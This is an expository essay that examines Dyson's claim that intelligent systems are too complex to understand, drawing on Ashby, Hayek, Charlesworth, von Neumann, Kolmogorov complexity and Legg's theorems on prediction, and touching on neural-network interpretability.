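# Can intelligence be understood by its designers? The claim that systems complex enough to be intelligent cannot be understood

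## What the claim says and where it comes from

Dyson's third law of artificial intelligence is the claim that no system is both simple enough to understand and complicated enough to behave intelligently. If it is true, the people who build an intelligent machine will never fully understand how it works. The claim draws on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) and on older arguments about whether a mind can explain itself. It became a practical matter once engineers learned to train large neural networks, because nobody can yet fully explain how the most capable ones work.

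The historian of science and technology George Dyson stated the law in *The Third Law* (2019), an essay mostly about analog computing, by which he means computing whose complexity lies in a network's connections rather than in a program's code. He presents two other laws first. One, named after the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. He credits the other to the mathematician John von Neumann, who conjectured that a complex system is its own simplest description, so the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism itself. The third law is that any system "simple enough to be understandable" will be too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently "will be too complicated to understand". Dyson gives each law a short paragraph, and he neither proves the third nor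 derives it from the other two.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby's law is a theorem about regulation, which he set up as a game. One player, who stands for the disturbances that the world throws up, picks a row of a table. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet is the outcome. Suppose that no outcome occurs twice in the same column. Any given outcome then appears at most once per column, so a table with three columns contains it at most three times. If there are nine rows, the regulator cannot keep the number of different outcomes below three, however cleverly it plays. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and preferred to measure it in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

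log(outcomes) ≥ log(disturbances) − log(responses)

Only a wider range of responses can lower this minimum. Ashby gave the example of a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in distance and light. The photographer needs a camera with at least twenty settings for all the negatives to come out alike.

Ashby compared a regulator's possible responses with the disturbances it has to meet, whereas Dyson's paraphrase compares the complexity of the controller with the complexity of the thing it controls. A very large system that faces only a few kinds of disturbance needs only a few responses, and Ashby himself warned readers not to mistake size for the source of the difficulty. His result also implies that a regulator with too few responses still achieves some control, up to a limit set by how many different responses it has.

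The looser reading is still common. In *CODE*, an earlier conversation with Brockman, Dyson described the controller as "at least as complex" as what it controls. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference entry, states that the regulator's variety must equal or exceed that of the system it regulates. This is hard to reconcile with an example in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a longer article from the same project. A bacterium has two actions, raising or lowering the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and escapes poisons in surroundings far more varied than its actions. Ashby's mathematics allows for such cases. If each outcome may occur k times in a column, because many disturbances have the same effect whatever the regulator does, the minimum in the formula falls by a further log k.

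*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) is harsher, calling the law a "limited tautology" that does not apply generally. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the theorem concerns possible arrangements in a table and owes nothing to experiment. A tautology can still be useful, but this one applies to a real controller only where the table's conditions hold, which somebody has to check. Dyson also needs a claim about understanding, whereas Ashby's law is about control, and a thermostat can control a room's temperature without understanding anything. The law can support a narrower worry, that people supervising a machine can block only some of what it might do if they have few ways to intervene.

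### The form of the claim

The two halves of Dyson's third law are contrapositives. "If people can understand it, it is not intelligent" and "if it is intelligent, people cannot understand it" both rule out an intelligent system that people can understand. Dyson is therefore making one claim, and one intelligent system that somebody understood would refute it.

Dyson implicitly places every system on a single scale of complexity. He assumes that nobody can understand a system above some point u on this scale, and that no system below another point i can behave intelligently. According to the third law, i lies above u.

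It is easy to accept that both points exist. Human minds are finite, so some systems are presumably too complex for people to understand, and nobody expects a light switch to be intelligent. The claim depends on the order of the two points. If i lay below u, a system whose complexity fell between them could be both intelligent and understandable. Neither would be guaranteed, since a thunderstorm is very complicated and has no intelligence, and people may fail to understand a simple thing because no one has studied it. An intelligent machine that baffles its makers does not establish the third law, because it may lie above both points, or its makers may have built it in a more complicated way than the task required. Dyson needs the stronger result that no design simple enough to understand would have been intelligent.

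The picture also assumes that both points lie on one scale, but "complexity" has several meanings, and even a small system can be complex in one sense and simple in another. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. The game is therefore complicated if measured by the number of possible games, but trivial if measured by the length of the rules. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, describes a program he had put on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. The program was tiny but still beyond the reach of an observer who saw only its answers,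 though someone who could read the code would have been in a different position.

So anyone who defends the third law has to say which kind of complexity intelligence needs. It might be the number of parts, the range of behaviour, or the length of the shortest program that computes the same function (Kolmogorov complexity). If intelligence needs a lot of one kind, but a lot of another kind makes a system impossible to understand, then i and u are on different scales and can't be compared until someone shows how the scales are related.

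The claim also depends on what counts as understanding. A complete understanding, the strictest standard, is an account that a person can grasp and from which everything the system does would follow. A partial understanding is a true account of some of the system's parts, principles or behaviours that leaves others unexplained. An instrumental understanding is knowledge good enough to predict, test, use or correct the system for some stated purpose, whether or not it includes how the system works. The point u moves up the scale as the standard relaxes. Dyson seems to mean complete understanding, since he writes of what it takes to "fully understand" a brain. That standard makes the law easier to believe but less interesting. He told Brockman that no one could engineer something as complicated as Windows 95 from scratch, and presumably no one has a complete account of it in their head either.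 If u is that low, a great many machines with no intelligence lie above it, and we would learn little from the law about intelligence in particular.

The claim also depends on whose understanding is meant. One unaided person has a lower u than a research community that divides the work, keeps records and uses instruments. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no mind can fully explain another as complex as itself, which doesn't rule out a more complex mind doing so. Similarly, Lillicrap and Kording allow that humans may never understand a network trained on a complex task, but that some future superhuman AI might. Whether that would count against the third law depends on whether Dyson's "understandable" means understandable by humans.

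### The loophole

Dyson argues that the third law is no reason to dismiss concerns about superhuman machines. Even if intelligence is too complicated to understand, people might still build it, because "it is entirely possible to build something without understanding it." Evolution produced nervous systems this way, and people regularly build things they don't understand. Programmers assemble large software from components they already know to work, without understanding every component in full. Dyson's other cases involve even less design. For example, an engineer who wants a live map of road traffic can give drivers the map in exchange for reports of their own speed. Drivers then use the map to choose their routes, which changes the traffic. The result is a control system with no control room, and the only model of the system is the system itself. Dyson's *AI That Evolves in the Wild* makes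 the stronger claim that people are now building analog computers on a large scale with nobody organising it.

Turing had proposed another way through the same gap seventy years earlier. He estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years at his own rate of programming might write a program that could pass for a human in conversation, if they discarded none of their work. To get there faster, he suggested writing a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, partly with reward and punishment signals that made some of its actions more likely and others less. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

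Turing also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. In ordinary computation, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine gives up that aim, especially in the later stages of the machine's education. Turing thought this suited the purpose, because intelligent behaviour presumably departs slightly from the complete discipline of computation. His remark is much weaker than Dyson's law, because it only predicts what teachers will usually know and doesn't rule out learning more by looking inside the machine.

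Dyson concludes from the loophole that provably "good" AI is a myth and that our relationship with true AI will always be a matter of "faith, not proof". To get this from the third law, he also needs the premise that proving a system's good behaviour requires understanding the system completely. But a mathematician can sometimes prove one property of an object while knowing little else about it. Dyson also leaves out evidence, which is stronger than faith and weaker than proof. Turing's teacher, who can partly predict the pupil, has evidence of this kind.

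### What there is to understand

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their makers produce them by a method not far from Turing's. A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights and the layout of the units together determine what the network does. Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start as more or less random numbers, and a training program then feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and changes every weight a little to reduce the error. A language model is trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. After very many such steps, the network performs well, and its abilities are stored in the weights.

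Dyson had doubts about calling such systems neural networks, since most are simulations running on digital computers. But his description of analog computing fits them well enough, because their code is short and their complexity is in the connections.

"Do we understand it?" can mean several things, and the answers differ. A person might understand intelligence in general, which would take a theory that covered both brains and machines. A person might instead understand a training method, as many people do. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn how such code works in an ordinary course. Understanding one trained system is much harder. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."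 Lillicrap and Kording could inspect every weight and every intermediate result of an image classifier and still be unable to say how it told a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at the numbers. Such a system is opaque, meaning that its designers can examine every part but cannot state how it works.

Size is part of the difficulty. At one line a second, a person could read those 100 lines of code in under two minutes. A large language model may have 100 billion weights, and reading them at one a second, without sleep, would take about 3,200 years. Nobody could understand such a model by reading its weights one by one, but that doesn't settle whether a shorter account of the network exists.

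Finally, a person might understand a single behaviour of a trained system, such as how it adds two numbers or closes a bracket. Interpretability researchers try to find out how a system produces its behaviour. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside the network, using the concepts of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that stands for something identifiable. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers found early examples by inspecting single units by hand. Some units kept track of quotation marks, brackets or line length, although nobody had trained the networks to have such units. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation; *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes it as the portion of a model responsible for a specific task. Researchers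 test a proposed circuit by altering the activity of its parts and checking whether the behaviour changes as their account predicts.

These distinctions are fairly standard in the study of networks. *Hyper-Representations* (2024), for instance, treats a network's behaviour, its weights and the settings that produced it as separate objects of study. Dyson's essay shifts between them. The comfort he describes concerns intelligence in general, which people suppose they must understand before they can build it. The law is about particular systems, each taken whole. The loophole, in the case of neural networks, is that people who understand only the training method can still make a system that nobody understands. An opaque language model is therefore poor evidence that intelligence in general cannot be understood. And a researcher who explained one of its circuits perfectly would not have refuted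 Dyson, because the rest of the model would remain unexplained.

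## The argument that no mind can fully explain its equal

An older saying makes a claim like Dyson's about the human brain: if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. Writers usually credit Emerson Pugh and give a date of about 1938, on thin evidence. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, found nothing in print before 1977, when George Edgin Pugh put the saying at the head of a chapter in *The Biological Origin of Human Values* and added in a footnote that he had it from his father "around 1938". The date therefore rests on a son's memory from almost forty years earlier. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* identifies the father as a physicist. Quotewise and Smith, in *Comments on AI Quotes*, confuse him with Emerson W. Pugh, an IBM engineer born in 1929. Other writers credit the biologist Lyall Watson, but O'Toole's earliest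 evidence for him dates from 1980.

According to the saying, the point u from the previous section, above which nobody can understand a system, rises with the complexity of the brain doing the understanding but always stays below it. The saying gives no reason why u must stay below. A simpler brain would be easier to understand but also worse at understanding, and the saying doesn't show which effect would be larger.

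### Hayek's argument from classification

Hayek tried to supply the missing reason in the last chapter of *The Sensory Order* (1952), which presents a theory of perception he had first sketched as a student more than thirty years earlier.

He starts from the idea that perceiving is a kind of sorting. A nerve impulse has no quality of its own. It counts as a sensation of red, for example, because of the further impulses it sets off in combination with others, and impulses with the same effects belong to the same class. Explaining is the same activity on a larger scale. The brain combines several of these classes into a model of a situation. Past experience has fixed how each element acts in different combinations, so the model shows what they will do together. Someone with such a model can say which elements a result depended on and how changing one of them would have changed the result.

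Hayek measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the apparatus classifies it, and the apparatus's complexity by the far larger number of classes to which it can respond differently. Suppose objects can differ in ten properties, each either present or absent. Ten facts describe any one object, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of object, so an apparatus that treats every kind differently needs 1,024 responses. An apparatus that builds models must be more complex still, because it has to represent how each element would behave in many situations besides the actual one.

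Hayek extends the argument to brains by considering an apparatus that has to classify other classifying devices. A complete description of one such device would state what it does with each of the 1,024 kinds. Even if a device can only accept or reject, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible devices, a number with 309 digits, and an apparatus that could tell them all apart would need that many responses. Hayek concludes that whatever explains must be more complex than what it explains, so no brain can fully explain its own workings or those of an equally complex brain. A more complex brain might explain ours but not itself, and so on upwards. He calls this limit absolute, unlike the practical limits in meteorology or biology, where there are too many variables to handle but people can hope to do better.

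He illustrates the principle with two machines. One sorts objects by length, and it must be able to respond differently to many lengths, although each object has only one. The other is a calculating machine that can display numbers up to 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 ways to reach that total by adding two numbers, and 499,999,999 ways to reach 999,999,998 by adding two different numbers. Together, these additions already equal the highest number the machine can display. Including all the smaller totals, there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ additions of two numbers, so the machine cannot display how many sums it can do.

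### Whether an explanation must contain everything at once

The calculating machine also shows where the argument is weak. The number of additions it can perform is far larger than any number it can display, yet a child who has learned to carry digits understands all of them, because they follow from one short rule. Hayek counts the cases an apparatus must tell apart, but a rule can cover any number of cases.

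The same goes for the sorting devices. Almost all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible devices follow no pattern and can be described only by listing their 1,024 verdicts. But a device that accepts whatever has the third property takes one sentence to describe, and a person can explain it without being able to tell it apart from every other possible device. Hayek's reasoning is sound for an apparatus that has to handle anything in a given range, but he applies it to a particular thing within the range, which may be much easier to explain than most of the others. Counting possibilities doesn't settle whether a brain or a trained network has a short description.

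He also assumes that the explainer has to contain the whole model at once. Computers get around this kind of limit by working in stages. A universal Turing machine, the theoretical model of a programmable computer, has a small, fixed set of instructions. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) describes how it finds another machine's instructions encoded on its tape, then fetches and executes them. The other machine can be far more complicated than the universal one. It can even be a copy of the universal machine, if there is enough tape. A mathematician who checks a long proof line by line on paper works in a similar way.

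A defender of the limit could answer that carrying out instructions one at a time isn't understanding them, and that someone who has checked every line of a proof may still not see why the theorem is true. That is fair, but the limit then depends on what counts as complete understanding. If it means having the whole account in view at once, the limit is very plausible, though by that standard people don't completely understand long proofs or a good deal of ordinary engineering either. If a person may build up an understanding in stages and look things up, the counting argument no longer gives an absolute limit. The remaining obstacles are time and paper, which are practical limits of the kind Hayek thought people could push back.

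Hayek argues that the brain can't fully explain itself even one mental process at a time. He says a mental process is what it is because of its relations to all the others, so nobody can fully explain one without explaining the rest. By a full explanation he means one in purely physical terms that mentions no mental event without explaining it too. A psychologist might explain mental arithmetic by saying that people add the units, remember the digit to carry, and then add the tens. By Hayek's standard, that explanation is incomplete until someone also explains remembering and whatever remembering depends on.

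Hayek is right by that standard, but the psychologist's account may still be true and may correctly predict which sums people get wrong. Hayek thought that people could learn the principle on which the brain works without knowing the details. He had no measurements of how strongly one mental process depends on the others. If the dependence is weak in most cases, an explanation that ignores most of the mind will leave out very little. Researchers can test this by experiment, at least in an artificial network.

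### Charlesworth's theorem

*Cognitive Closure* (2008), a blog post by Man Without Qualities that discusses Pugh's saying alongside Hayek's limit, attributes the problem to self-reference, since the mind would be both what explains and what is explained. Hayek did write that the idea of a mind directly explaining its own operations involves a contradiction. But his counting argument does not depend on self-reference, because it applies equally to someone else's brain.

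Arthur Charlesworth of the University of Richmond published a mathematical result on the same subject, the Comprehensibility Theorem, in a logic journal in 2006. Self-reference is essential to it. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) restates it for AI researchers. The theorem is about halting problems, which ask whether a given program would ever stop if it had unlimited time and memory. Even for a very short program, this can be extremely hard to answer. One of Charlesworth's examples is a program of fewer than two dozen lines that looks for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stops only if it finds some. Fermat asserted in 1637 that there are none, which would mean that the program never stops, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove him right. Turing showed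 that no program can answer every halting question correctly.

The theorem concerns an agent A, which may be a person, a robot or a program, and a piece of software S that tries to answer halting questions. It states that if A can correctly deduce certain facts about the correctness of S, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's ability to settle halting problems. For every program P, A must be able to prove whether or not S gives a wrong answer about P. If S gives an answer and there is a proof of what that answer is, A must be able to produce such a proof. A must also be able to prove that whatever S outputs is an attempt to answer the question, and to draw a few elementary inferences from these facts. Charlesworth used the word "understand" for what A does in 2006, but replaced it with "correctly deduce" in 2014 because the proof is entirely about deductions.

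The proof uses a program that can be constructed from S. Charlesworth calls it CheckMate in an informal version of the argument. CheckMate runs S on the question of whether CheckMate will halt. If S answers that it will, CheckMate loops forever. If S answers that it won't, CheckMate halts. If S never answers, CheckMate waits forever. So S must either answer wrongly or not answer, and by assumption A can prove which. If S is wrong, A can prove what S answered and give the opposite answer. If S never answers, A can prove that CheckMate never halts. Either way, A correctly answers a question that S does not, and can prove that S does not.

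The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose had earlier used similar mathematics, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, to argue that human beings have insights no machine can have. Critics replied that the argument assumes people never contradict themselves, or at least know that their reasoning is sound. Charlesworth's argument doesn't need this assumption. A must be right about S but may be wrong about everything else, infinitely often, and S need not be right about even one question in a hundred. Charlesworth also keeps the vague notion of "what humans can prove" out of the mathematics, because it leads to paradoxes such as the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true". In the rigorous version, A's proofs must be formal proofs in a system that extends the standard axioms of arithmetic.

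The result about self-knowledge follows when A and S are the same program, one that answers halting questions. If A could make all the required deductions about itself, it could correctly prove that it lacks an ability it has. That is impossible, so no such agent can make all of them. Charlesworth extends the conclusion to fallible humans by adding an assumption, a thesis he credits to the computer scientist Donald Knuth.

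He has a proof where Hayek had only an argument, but the proof covers very little of what people ordinarily mean by understanding. An engineer who understands a braking system can say what the parts do and why the car stops, but isn't expected to prove infinitely many statements about how the system would answer questions on other programs. A can also meet the theorem's condition with hardly any insight into S. If S is a program that never answers anything, A can easily prove all that the condition requires, but it is obvious without the theorem that S lacks A's ability.

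The conclusion is also narrow. S has to fall short of A on only one halting question, which A can construct from S's own code. S might do better than A at every other halting question, and at chess and translation too, so the conclusion is weaker than the half of Dyson's law it resembles, that whatever A understands must fall short of A.

### A conflict between trust and ability

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use a related construction to prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, under strict definitions of these terms. An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". People trust a system if they assume it is accurate. A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

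Given a system that determines whether programs terminate on every input, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that takes as input another program and a record of the system at work. It checks whether the record is a genuine run in which the system certified that the other program always terminates. If it isn't, the constructed program stops at once. If it is, the constructed program runs the other program on the same pair and returns an output different from that program's.

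When the system is accurate, this program always terminates, because it only runs programs that the system has correctly certified. People who trust the system can use this short proof to show that the program terminates, but the system itself can never certify it. If it did, somebody could give the program a copy of itself along with the record of that certification, and the program would have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible. An accurate system must therefore abstain on a problem that people who trust it can solve.

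Retraining the system to handle this case doesn't help, because there is another program of the same kind that the new system can't handle. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to questions with a finite answer, such as whether a program halts within T steps. For any T, there is a case with a short proof that the program does not halt in time, but an accurate system has to run for almost T steps to avoid answering "don't know". They also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy and show that if a system always finishes and gives probabilities that are never off by more than 0.25, it always abstains on some program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

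They acknowledge that these are worst cases, and that an accurate system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they don't claim that humans surpass machines in general. The human advantage here comes from an assumption about the system, and a second AI system that made the same assumption could give the same proof. Their standard of human-level reasoning is also one that few individual people could meet, because a system must have a chance of solving anything that any human can prove.

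The theorem bears only indirectly on understanding. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to come from any source, so people could trust a system after years of successful tests without knowing how it works. But the result matters to someone who wants to understand a machine in order to rely on it completely, because if that reliance is justified, there are limits on what the machine can do. The theorem doesn't constrain today's language models, because they make false statements and so don't meet its definition of accuracy.

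### From "cannot be understood" to "cannot be built"

None of these results rules out building an intelligent machine, and Hayek left that possibility open. He thought that people who knew only the principle by which the brain works might build a machine that fully reproduced the brain's action and predicted what the brain would do. He compared this to building a calculator, whose designers know what rules its answers will obey but not what the answers will be. Dyson's loophole depends on the same difference between building something and understanding it.

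In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system with the full range of human abilities, is impossible. Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, sets out their reasoning. They hold that AI uses mathematics to model the functions of the human brain, and that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the brain in software. But the brain is a complex system, and they say nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that predicts what it will do. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

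The argument depends mostly on its last premise. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the behaviour of a complex system depends on more than the previous step or two, and that averaging over space and time loses information about it. In their view, no predictive model can fit data from such a system, and even an approximate model will diverge from reality exponentially fast. They apply this to systems that learn as well as to handwritten programs. A network needs suitable examples to learn from, and they argue that no one can draw an adequate sample of human conversation.

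Rapaport replies that "cannot" may mean either that nobody at present knows how to model complex systems or that there could never be a way to do it. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second, and they give the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility. But Turing proved that the halting problem is unsolvable, and they offer no comparable proof about complex systems. They survey existing methods and find them inadequate, then cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg against the prospect of a mathematical revolution large enough to help. Rapaport suggests that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have argued in the same way that physics could not be understood. He adds that a textbook on complex systems cited by Landgrebe and Smith rejects the view that such systems are incomprehensible.

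Rapaport also denies that AGI requires an emulation of the brain. An emulation goes through the same steps as the original, whereas a simulation only has to produce the same results. He thinks a simulation is enough for AGI, and that it doesn't have to be perfect, since humans aren't either. Human drivers get through traffic that they can't predict exactly, and they sometimes crash. Rapaport would judge a self-driving car by whether it had fewer serious accidents, while Landgrebe and Smith ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof. He notes that their own examples of systems beyond exact analysis include steam engines and computers, which people have been able to build.

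This is a good answer to the claim of impossibility, though it doesn't show that AGI is possible. Rapaport doubted in 2023 that language models understood anything, and he expected AGI to need other methods as well. But Landgrebe and Smith also made a more specific claim that now looks wrong. They wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout a conversation. By the time he replied, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did this. Its makers had not emulated a brain and had no mathematical theory of conversation. Whether or not ChatGPT is intelligent, they got further without understanding than the argument implies is possible.

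### What the limit leaves open

Hayek's argument still implies that one mind cannot hold a complete account of itself, or of its equal, in view all at once. That is far from enough to establish Dyson's third law, which covers every intelligent system, including any simpler than a human brain. Hayek's argument gives no reason why a person couldn't explain one of these simpler systems. A defender of the third law would have to show that nothing much simpler than a brain can be intelligent.

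The limit also applies to each explainer separately. A thousand people might each work out one part of a machine as complex as a brain and write down their findings so that they fit together. None of them would have the complete account in their head, so by the strictest standard nobody would understand the machine, but between them they might be able to answer any question about it. Hayek would object that no part has a character of its own apart from the whole. He argued this about minds, and it may not be true of machines.

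## The argument from the complexity of prediction and explanation

Hayek compared a mind with whatever it was trying to explain. Other arguments for the third law compare a system with its shortest description instead of with the mind trying to understand it. If an intelligent system has no description much shorter than itself, there may be no simpler account of it for anyone to learn, however clever they are.

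### A thing as its own simplest description

The idea goes back to 1948, when von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, discussed a result by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. They had shown that a network of very simple, idealised nerve cells can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. If someone can supply such a description of what a brain does, the result answers the claim that no mechanism could do it.

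Von Neumann doubted that anybody could fully describe "visual analogy", the way people see things as alike. Rules for recognising a triangle with three straight sides are easy to state. But people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps in their sides, or appear only as a patch of shading. Each addition makes the description longer, and he suspected that a complete list would be both very long and vague at its edges. Triangles are also a tiny part of what people can see as alike. He thought there was no telling whether a full account would take thousands of volumes or millions. He suggested that the simplest description of visual analogy might be the wiring of the part of the brain that detects it.

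Von Neumann returned to the subject in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited as part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). There he estimated that the visual brain contains about two billion switching units and stated the conjecture more generally. A description in words of what a simple machine does is shorter than the machine's complete circuit diagram. For a very complicated machine, listing the circuit may be quicker than describing everything the machine would do in all conceivable conditions.

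He had little evidence for this reversal. He cited a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, admitting that he was twisting it a little, but Burks knew of no such theorem. He also cited a consequence of Turing's result about halting problems, but that result concerns methods that must work for all machines. One particular machine, such as the visual part of a brain, may still have a short description.

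Dyson turned the conjecture into a law, though von Neumann wrote only that it might be true. Von Neumann still believed that people needed a new logical theory to understand very complicated automata, and thought that logic might have to become more like neurology in the process. He saw the difficulty as a reason to look for a different kind of description.

### Description length and running time

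Mathematicians later made the idea of a simplest description exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits of the pattern 101010... have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. Changing the programming language changes these figures by at most a fixed amount, and no program can compute the complexity of every object.

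By this measure, the conjecture is false for some trained networks. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself needs no examples, so its code and the starting value of its random-number generator are enough to reproduce every weight in the finished network. The network may have many millions of weights, but its Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than the length of that code. Yet reading the code doesn't help someone understand why the network made a particular move. Kolmogorov complexity measures only how much information it takes to reproduce the network, so a network with low Kolmogorov complexity can still be hard to understand.

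In 1964, Ray Solomonoff used the length of programs to define an ideal method of prediction. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight, and the method predicts the continuation whose programs have the most total weight. It quickly learns to predict anything that a program can generate. But no computer can carry it out, because that would require solving the halting problem.

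The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by going through its steps. Even a very short program may be irreducible. Someone who understood every line of such a program would still have to run it to learn what it does on its millionth step. A person can therefore fully understand how a system works and still be unable to say in advance what it will do.

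### Sequences that defeat a predictor

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved that no program a computer can run is nearly as simple and as general as Solomonoff induction (Legg, 2006, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*).

His predictors are programs that read any finite string of 0s and 1s and guess the next bit. A predictor may use any amount of time and memory, but it must always give an answer. The sequences to be predicted are infinite, and each is the output of some program. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right.

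A predictor can be much simpler than what it predicts. The program that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, however complicated the part before the run. But for every predictor, we can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong. The first bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess on the empty string, and each later bit is the opposite of its guess given all the bits before it.

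Suppose each bit of a sequence is chosen to be the opposite of what a rule predicts. The rule "repeat the last bit, starting with 0" first predicts 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next bit is 0. The result is 101010..., which a small child could continue, but the rule gets every bit wrong. A better rule is to repeat the second-to-last bit, predicting 0 for the first two bits. It gets all of 101010... right except the first bit. But choosing the opposite of this rule's predictions gives 11001100..., and the rule gets every bit of that sequence wrong.

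The opposite sequence is about as simple as the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping its answers. The sequence's complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most c bits, where c is the length of the extra instructions and is the same for every predictor. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help, because the program can always choose the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess, and the predictor then does no better than tossing a coin. Charlesworth's CheckMate program uses the same method against software that answers halting questions.

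Now suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It doesn't learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. But the complexity of the opposite sequence is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the complexity of the predictor. Therefore:

K(p) > n − c

So a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must be about that complex itself, even with unlimited time and data. Legg also shows that it need not be much more complex. He describes a predictor that contains h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed enough, then copies the first one that agrees with the data so far. Programs that stop early eventually drop out, and one of those that remain generates the sequence,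 so the predictions become correct. For n = 1,000, this predictor takes about 1,021 bits plus a fixed amount of code.

His other main theorem is that, for large n, a set of axioms that never leads to a false conclusion can't prove of any particular program that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a search program could go through all possible proofs one after another, stop at the first one showing that some program learns all these sequences, and print that program. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down, so the predictor it prints would have a complexity of little more than log₂ n. But a predictor that learns all these sequences must have a complexity of about n or more, which is a contradiction when n is large.

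Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, this limit applies from about n = 1,000, though he doesn't show the calculation. A thousand bits is roughly the length of a text message. He concludes that mathematicians cannot discover extremely powerful predictors by proof, and that building very general ones must at some point become mainly experimental. He also applies this to machines that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring a reward.

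This supports Dyson's loophole better than it supports the third law. The predictor that contains h is complex, and beyond the limit nobody can prove that a given version works, but only because nobody can prove that it has the right value for the number h. A few sentences can explain its method and why it would succeed if h were correct. The theorem rules out a proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence in a very large class. People may still be able to prove that it learns many particular sequences, and to explain accurately how it does so.

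### Slow sequences and limited computers

A lemma in the same paper greatly reduces the practical importance of these theorems. Suppose a program generates a sequence and, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit. Legg proves that one short predictor learns all such sequences, however long the programs that generate them. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It discards the programs whose output disagrees with the data and predicts the next bit given by the first remaining program. Eventually n is large enough to include the program that generates the sequence, and the predictor has discarded every earlier program that gives a wrong bit.

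The predictor is too slow to use. After 50 bits, it has to run about 2⁵¹ programs for 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in all. A machine that carried out 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 160,000 years to make that guess. But the predictor is short and easy to understand.

Therefore, only sequences that take an enormous time to generate demand a complex predictor. Any program that generates such a sequence must need at least 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit, for infinitely many values of n. When n is 300, this is more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. The same result holds for even faster-growing limits, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. If the regularities of the world come from processes that a computer could imitate at any ordinary speed, none of them is a sequence of this kind, and the theorem gives no reason why a machine that learns them has to be complex.

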